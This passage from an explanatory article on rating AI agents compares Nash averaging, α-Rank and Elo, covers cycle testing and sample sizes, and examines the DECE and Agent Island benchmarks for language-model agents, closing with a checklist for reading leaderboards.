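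Nash averages can also change abruptly when one win rate changes slightly. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and C beats A 51% of the time. All three agents get a Nash average of zero. If A instead wins 51% of its matches against C, A beats everyone and the Nash mix consists of A alone. B then drops to about 260 points below A, while C is only 7 points below, although B beats C easily. A's share under α-Rank also jumps, from a third to 100%, whereas A's Elo lead over B grows only from 75 to 80 points. By the sample-size formula, telling the two cases apart takes about 19,600 matches between A and C.

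Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, calculated how many matches are enough for α-Rank to give exactly the right result. With very large α, n matches for each line-up suffice if

n > 8 × M² × ln(2 × S × K / δ) / Δ²

Payoffs lie between −M and M, S is the number of possible line-ups, K is the number of players in a match, and δ is the allowed chance of an error. Δ is the smallest change in a player's payoff from replacing one agent. For two-player matches among five agents, scored +1 or −1, with Δ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula requires about 6,100 matches per line-up. Halving Δ quadruples that number, so close competitors take many matches to tell apart, as they do under any other method.

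Ratings based on an equilibrium also tend to produce ties at the top. Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to August 2024 results from LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models. They treated the data as a three-player game. Two players choose models and try to outscore each other, and the third chooses the task and earns more when the scores are far apart. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place, each strong on different tasks. Marris and colleagues argue that such models should be grouped together unless there is a reason to value some tasks more. This is reasonable, but anyone choosing one of the four still has to decide which tasks matter.

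The third player also addresses a problem with earlier uses of Nash averaging. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) argues that when agents play against tasks, the equilibrium can give many tasks no weight and concentrate on the hardest, a problem the paper calls "adversarial task selection". For example, Balduzzi and colleagues compared 20 players on 54 Atari games and found that humans tied with the best programs. They concluded that the collection contained too many games that suit programs. An equally good explanation is that the method gave most weight to the few games where humans still had an advantage.

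### The case for simple ratings

For many benchmarks, Elo or Bradley–Terry ratings are still the better choice. A 100-point Elo gap corresponds to a 64% chance of winning for the higher-rated agent, while an α-Rank share of 40% doesn't show how often an agent wins. With a large α, α-Rank also gives zero to every agent outside the leading group, so it cannot separate a mediocre agent from a very weak one. Elo ratings also change little when one result changes slightly.

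Ratings are also accurate enough when the cyclic part is small. If no pair has a cyclic part of more than 10 points, the ratings correctly order every pair more than 10 points apart, and their predictions are wrong by at most about 1.4 percentage points. A designer who only needs to tell strong agents from weak ones can tolerate cyclic parts of 50 points or more.

Lanctot and colleagues compared ranking algorithms and called Elo "a consistently reliable choice" in practice, despite its well-known failures in theory. They compared agents by their scores on separate tasks, so their result is evidence that Elo works when different tasks favour different agents. It doesn't show that Elo works when agents counter each other's style, so the designer of a head-to-head tournament has to check whether they do.

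### Testing for cycles and choosing what to publish

Luck alone often produces an apparent cycle. If three identical agents play each other and no pair ties, their results form a cycle a quarter of the time. Three agents rated 1500, 1510 and 1520 that play 100 matches per pair still appear to form one about a fifth of the time. With gaps of 200 points between neighbours, this almost never happens. False cycles are therefore most common among close competitors, where real ones are also most likely.

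A designer can separate the two in the following way:

1. Balance the seats, then fit Elo ratings to all the results and calculate the cyclic part for every pair. If an agent won all or none of its matches against another, add half a win to each side first, because the gap would otherwise be infinite.

2. Check whether the cyclic parts are larger than luck would produce. Simulate the tournament 1,000 times with the fitted ratings as the true strengths and the same number of matches per pair, and refit the ratings each time. If the real cyclic parts, squared and added up, exceed those of 95% of the simulations, the ratings miss something real.

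3. Look for cycles in which every link is statistically significant. In the example where A beats B by 100 points, B beats C by 100 and C beats A by 40, the three gaps around the cycle add up to 240 points, but would add up to zero if Elo were right. With 100 matches per pair, that sum has a standard error of about 62 points, so the ratings clearly don't fit. But C's 56% against A could easily be luck, and confirming it takes about 600 matches. Until then, the designer knows that Elo is inaccurate but not that a cycle exists. When checking many triples, correct for the number of comparisons.

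4. If the designer uses α-Rank, follow Rowland and colleagues and calculate the range of ratings that are possible within the confidence intervals of the payoff table. A range from 0% to 100% for a leading agent means that the data don't yet determine its place.

If the cyclic parts are no larger than chance would produce, it is appropriate to publish a single ranking with confidence intervals. The designer should also state how large a cyclic part the tournament could have detected, since a short tournament will miss all but the strongest cycles.

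If cycles occur only among agents of similar strength, tiers represent the results more accurately than a ranking. One way to form them is to draw an arrow from each agent to every agent that it is not significantly worse than, and to put two agents in the same tier if the arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other agents. Every agent in a higher tier is then significantly better, in direct matches, than every agent in a lower one. In the four-agent example, with 200 matches per pair, A, B and C form the top tier and D the bottom one. However, if each agent in a chain is not significantly different from the next, they all end up in one tier, even if the first and last differ greatly in strength. The method therefore needs enough matches to show which agent is better in most pairs.

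If cycles connect agents across most of the field, tiers don't help either, because nearly all the agents end up in the same tier. The designer should then publish the full payoff table so that users can look up results against the opponents they expect to face. If a contest needs a single winner, the organisers can set each opponent's weight in advance and tell the entrants.

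## Two recent benchmarks examined

DECE and Agent Island are 2026 benchmarks for language-model agents. DECE tests 12 agents in ten board games, and Agent Island tests 49 models in one game of persuasion and voting. Both include measures of uncertainty with their rankings, so readers can check how finely each benchmark separates agents.

### How DECE works

*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DECE (Diverse Eurogame Competitive Environments). In Eurogames, players build up an economy or a layout over many turns and compete for shared resources. The ten games range from short ones such as Splendor and Azul to Brass: Birmingham and Ark Nova, where a typical match takes several hundred decisions. Players cannot talk to each other.

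Each of the 12 agents is a language model combined with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its memory. The agents use nine models and four harnesses in total. Every game has 48 three-player matches, and each agent plays 12 of them, four in each seat. An agent's score in a match is the share of opponents it outranks, with ties counting as half, so without ties first place scores 100%, second place 50% and last place 0%. The overall score is the unweighted average over the ten games, and the confidence intervals come from resampling whole matches.

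These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Agent | Splendor | Century | Azul | Carcassonne | Brass | Ark Nova | All ten games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol with OpenCode | 54.2 | 87.5 | 66.7 | 81.2 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol with Codex | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max with Qwen Code | 70.8 | 75.0 | 79.2 | 91.7 | 54.2 | 37.5 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenCode | 58.3 | 50.0 | 45.8 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 58.3 | 54.2 |
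| GPT-5.6-Terra with Codex | 37.5 | 70.8 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 79.2 | 75.0 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus with OpenCode | 20.8 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 18.8 | 29.2 | 4.2 | 16.0 |

### DECE's verdict on strong and weak agents

DECE separates strong agents from weak ones very well. The top agent's 95% interval runs from 69.7% to 81.3% and the bottom agent's from 11.3% to 21.2%. The top agent also outscored the bottom one in all ten games.

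The scale also extends below the weakest agent. Zhang and colleagues ran 60 separate matches in which a player that picks legal moves at random faced two of the language-model agents. It scored 0.8%, outranking one opponent out of 120. A conventional search program without a language model scored 44.6%, which was higher than the scores of five of the 12 agents.

### DECE's verdict on close competitors

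The top two agents are 0.2 points apart, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +9. Both use the same model, GPT-5.6-Sol, so even a clear difference would have shown only which harness works better with that model.

That interval implies a standard error of about 4.6 points, so DECE has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 13 points. The largest gap between neighbours in the ranking is 12.3 points, and most are below 6. Combining the published intervals for each pair suggests that about 54 of the 66 pairs differ significantly, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The gap in each of the other 12 pairs is at most 8.3 points. Separating 54 pairs is a good result for only 480 matches, but the scores in those pairs are well apart.

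A finer ranking would be expensive. At the API prices Zhang and colleagues use, the 480 matches cost about $18,000. Detecting a gap of 5 points with 80% power would take about 3,100 matches and cost about $120,000.

Changing the harness can change a model's score by more than the gap between neighbours in the ranking. Qwen3.8-Max scored 11.9 points higher with Qwen Code than with OpenCode (interval 3.2 to 20.5). Only one gap between neighbours is larger than that, so a leaderboard that listed models without their harnesses would be misleading.

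### Agreement between halves of the matches

Zhang and colleagues estimated each game's split-half reliability much as He and colleagues did for *SocialGym*. They used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings from two random sets of 24 matches, and repeated this 2,000 times per game.

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of agents and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

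Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for exactly reversed ones. If there are no ties, two rankings agree on a share (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues use a version that adjusts for ties. In their results, τ averaged 0.47 over the ten games, which corresponds to agreement on about 73% of pairs. It ranged from 0.18 in Splendor (about 59% of pairs) to 0.69 in Ark Nova (about 84%).

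Most of this contrast comes from how widely the scores are spread. An average agent's score over 12 matches has a standard error of about 12 points. The 12 scores in Splendor have a standard deviation of only 15 points, so luck probably accounts for more than half of their variance. In Ark Nova the standard deviation is 27 points, which is more than luck alone could produce.

These figures understate the reliability of the full results because each agent plays only about six matches in each half. The usual correction is the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the correlation r between two full sets of matches from the correlation between two halves:

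r_full = 2 × r_half / (1 + r_half)

The formula applies to ordinary correlations, so tau must first be converted using r = sin(π × τ / 2), which holds for normally distributed scores. The average tau of 0.47 becomes a correlation of 0.67, which the formula raises to 0.80. Converting back gives a tau of 0.59, so if someone replayed all 48 matches of a typical game, the new ranking would agree with the old one on about 80% of pairs.

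### What the other nine games add

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the agents by their average score in nine games and compared the result with their ranking in the tenth. The average tau was 0.66. The nine other games predicted the ranking better than half of the tenth game's own matches did, but they also gave each agent 108 matches instead of about six.

To interpret the 0.66, it helps to know how high it could be. Even if all ten games tested exactly the same ability and the nine-game ranking were perfect, luck in the tenth game would still cause some disagreement. An estimate of this limit comes from taking the square root of r_full, which is the expected correlation between observed and exact scores, and converting it to a tau:

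| Game | Between halves | Between two full sets (estimate) | Limit for the other nine games (estimate) | Actual agreement with the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splendor | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Carcassonne | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Ark Nova | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Average of ten games | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The average of 0.66 is close to the limit of 0.71, so most of what makes an agent strong in nine games also makes it strong in the tenth. The ten-game average is therefore a much better basis for a ranking than any single game. The limits are rough because they come from only 12 agents, and the value for Carcassonne exceeds its limit.

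The rankings from Splendor and Ark Nova both agree less than average with those from the other games, but for different reasons. Splendor's ranking is too noisy to agree much better, so it needs more matches. Ark Nova's ranking is reliable but differs from the others, which suggests that the game rewards something the others do not. More matches would only confirm this difference, so Ark Nova's results are worth reporting separately.

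### An average that hides opposite results

GPT-5.6-Terra with Codex averaged 75.0% in Century, Brass and Ark Nova, but 36.8% in Azul, Harmonies and Carcassonne, where players arrange tiles or tokens in patterns. Its overall score of 50.2% makes it look like an average player.

Some of this contrast is probably luck. With 12 matches per game, an agent equally good at all ten games would still score about 25 points more in its best three than in its worst three. Terra's contrast is larger, at 38 points. In separate matches of Brass, Terra scored 91.7% with two players and 77.8% with four, so its strength in that game is fairly certain. The evidence for its weakness in the pattern games comes only from the original matches.

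DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenCode has a similar average, 54.2%, but scored between 37.5% and 62.5% in every game. If each game is treated as a line-up, the overall discriminating power (CD) between this agent and Terra is 4 points, while the per-line-up discriminating power (FD) is 18. With so few matches, even two identical agents would have an FD of about 13 points, so FD exaggerates the difference between DeepSeek and Terra. Even so, someone choosing an agent for a game like Brass should prefer Terra, although it ranks lower overall.

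*MINDGAMES* reached a similar conclusion about its four games, stating that live leaderboards "do not measure a single stable construct across environments".

### How Agent Island works

In Murphy's Agent Island, seven models drawn at random play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, the players hold private conversations in pairs, make a public case for staying in the game, and vote one player out. The last two each make a final speech, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. To win, a player has to survive the votes without alienating the players who are eliminated.

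Murphy turned the results of the 999 games into ratings with the Plackett–Luce model. This model gives each player a positive number λ, its skill, and makes the chance of winning proportional to it:

chance that player i wins = λ_i / (sum of λ over all players in the game)

For example, a player with a skill of 5.64 wins about 48% of games against six players with a skill of 1, while each of seven equally skilled players wins 14%. Only the ratios between skills matter. With two players, the formula is the same as Elo's, and a skill ratio of λ_A/λ_B corresponds to an Elo difference of 400 × log₁₀(λ_A/λ_B).

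This is the first step of the model for full placements described earlier. Murphy left out the later steps because only the winner counts in Agent Island.

The Bayesian analysis starts with a prior for each model, a broad range of plausible skills averaging 1, and uses the game results to narrow it. A model's rating is the average of its narrowed range, and its 95% credible interval covers the middle 95% of that range.

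### Agent Island's verdicts

For each pair of models, Murphy reports Cliff's delta, which is the probability that the first model is stronger minus the probability that the second one is. A value of 0 means that either order is equally likely, and 1 means that the order is certain. The table converts it into the probability that the order is right, and the predicted win rate into an Elo difference:

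| Pair (ranks) | Cliff's delta | Probability that the order is right | Predicted win rate | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 (1 and 2) | 0.996 | 99.8% | 64.4% | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex (2 and 3) | 0.312 | 65.6% | 52.0% | 14 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex and Kimi K2.5 (3 and 23) | 1.000 | over 99.9% | 77.8% | 218 |
| Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek R1 (23 and 42) | 0.969 | 98.5% | 76.7% | 207 |

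Agent Island is very good at telling strong models from weak ones. It also separates the leader from the runner-up, but the gap between them is not small, at about 100 Elo points. Its ordering of second and third place is little better than a guess. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex each played about 250 games, but if the estimated gap between them is correct, detecting it with 80% power would take about 12,000 games each.

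The last row shows that a larger lead can be less certain. Kimi K2.5's lead over DeepSeek R1 is twice as large as GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, but it is less certain because DeepSeek R1 played only 52 games and won two.

### Models with few games

GPT-5.2-pro ranks seventh with an estimated skill of 1.82, but it played only five games and won two. Its credible interval runs from 0.37, about the estimate for the model in 39th place, to 4.67, well above the estimate for second place. Claude Opus 4.6, which ranks sixth and played 270 games, has an interval from 1.25 to 2.78.

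GPT-5.4-pro lost the only game it played, yet it ranks 20th with an estimated skill of 0.89, just ahead of a Gemini 2.5 Pro version that won 28 of its 281 games. One loss in a seven-player game is little evidence about skill, so the estimate stays close to the prior average of 1. Requiring a minimum number of games to be ranked would avoid such results.

### What winner-takes-all scoring costs

Only the winner counts, so a model that narrowly loses the final gets the same result as one that the others vote out first. Murphy acknowledges that this makes skill slower to identify. The full finishing order could provide several times as much information as the winner alone, as in other games with many players.

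The loss is worst at the bottom of the table, where it creates a floor effect. Six models each played 16 to 32 games and won none. Their estimated skills, from 0.14 to 0.28, depend mostly on how many games they lost, so their order means very little.

Murphy could refit the model using the order of elimination, but this might measure something other than strength. Players may vote out a strong rival early because it is a threat, and an early exit would then be a sign of strength.

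### When the jury matters

Giving a model a single skill number means assuming that it is equally strong whoever else is playing. To test this, Murphy looked at finals between models from different providers. Voters from a finalist's own provider were 8.3 percentage points more likely to choose it than other voters were, with an interval from 4.7 to 11.8. The preference was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 for Anthropic finalists, and the Anthropic figure could easily be chance. Since the names are anonymous, one possible explanation is that models from the same provider argue in a similar style and find it convincing.

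To estimate roughly how much this can matter, suppose an OpenAI model reaches a final that would otherwise be even, and the five voters decide independently. That model's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 56% with one OpenAI model on the jury. With three, it rises to about 67%, equivalent to an advantage of more than 100 Elo points.

The preference probably has little effect on GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, since both come from OpenAI. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in fourth place, is only 34 Elo points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, in fifth, and a pool with fewer OpenAI models could plausibly reverse their order. Murphy points out that the scoring method does not account for such effects, and more games with the same pool would not remove them.

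### Newer models and a newer arena

Both rankings are out of date. Agent Island's results are from May 2026 or earlier, and DECE's strongest models came out in July and August. In the November 2026 ranking of 39 models in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra take the first four places, GPT-5.5 is fifth, and GPT-5.6 Sol is 13th.

This larger arena needed 147,015 matches instead of 384,200 because it gave more matches to close competitors. After each batch of results, its scheduler estimates how certain the order of each pair is and schedules fewer further matches for pairs whose order is clear. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other played 95.6% of their allowed matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%.

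To test the scheduler, the researchers replayed an earlier chess tournament in which every pair had played all its matches. Using 24% of the matches, the scheduler left 1.1% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 2.1% when the same number of matches was spread evenly over all pairs.

The final ranking separates 693 of the 741 pairs of models, a larger share than in DECE, but close competitors are still hard to tell apart. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, in second and third place, are 5 Elo points apart with overlapping intervals, and neighbours in the middle of the table are at most 9 points apart. The limits on matches per pair were set for practical reasons, not by a power calculation, so a close pair can reach its limit with its order still unclear.

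A single overall rating is also insufficient, even when it is based on many matches. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first overall by 63 points but has the lowest rating of all 39 models in one of the board games.

### A checklist for reading a leaderboard

1. Find out what each entry is. It should give the model version, the harness and the date of the test.

2. Count the matches each agent played in each game, and ignore the exact rank of any agent with only a few.

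3. Look for a random or very simple player. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the weakest agents can play at all.

4. For two neighbours, look for an interval for the difference between them. If there is none, estimate it from their separate intervals, and treat the order as unknown if the result includes zero.

5. Read the size of a lead and the confidence in it as two separate facts.

6. Check the results game by game, and give most weight to the games closest to the intended use. If a game's ranking looks unusual, check its split-half reliability before explaining the difference.

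7. Ask who the co-players were and whether they could favour some agents. If the order changes when one group of co-players is left out, the ranking holds only for that pool.
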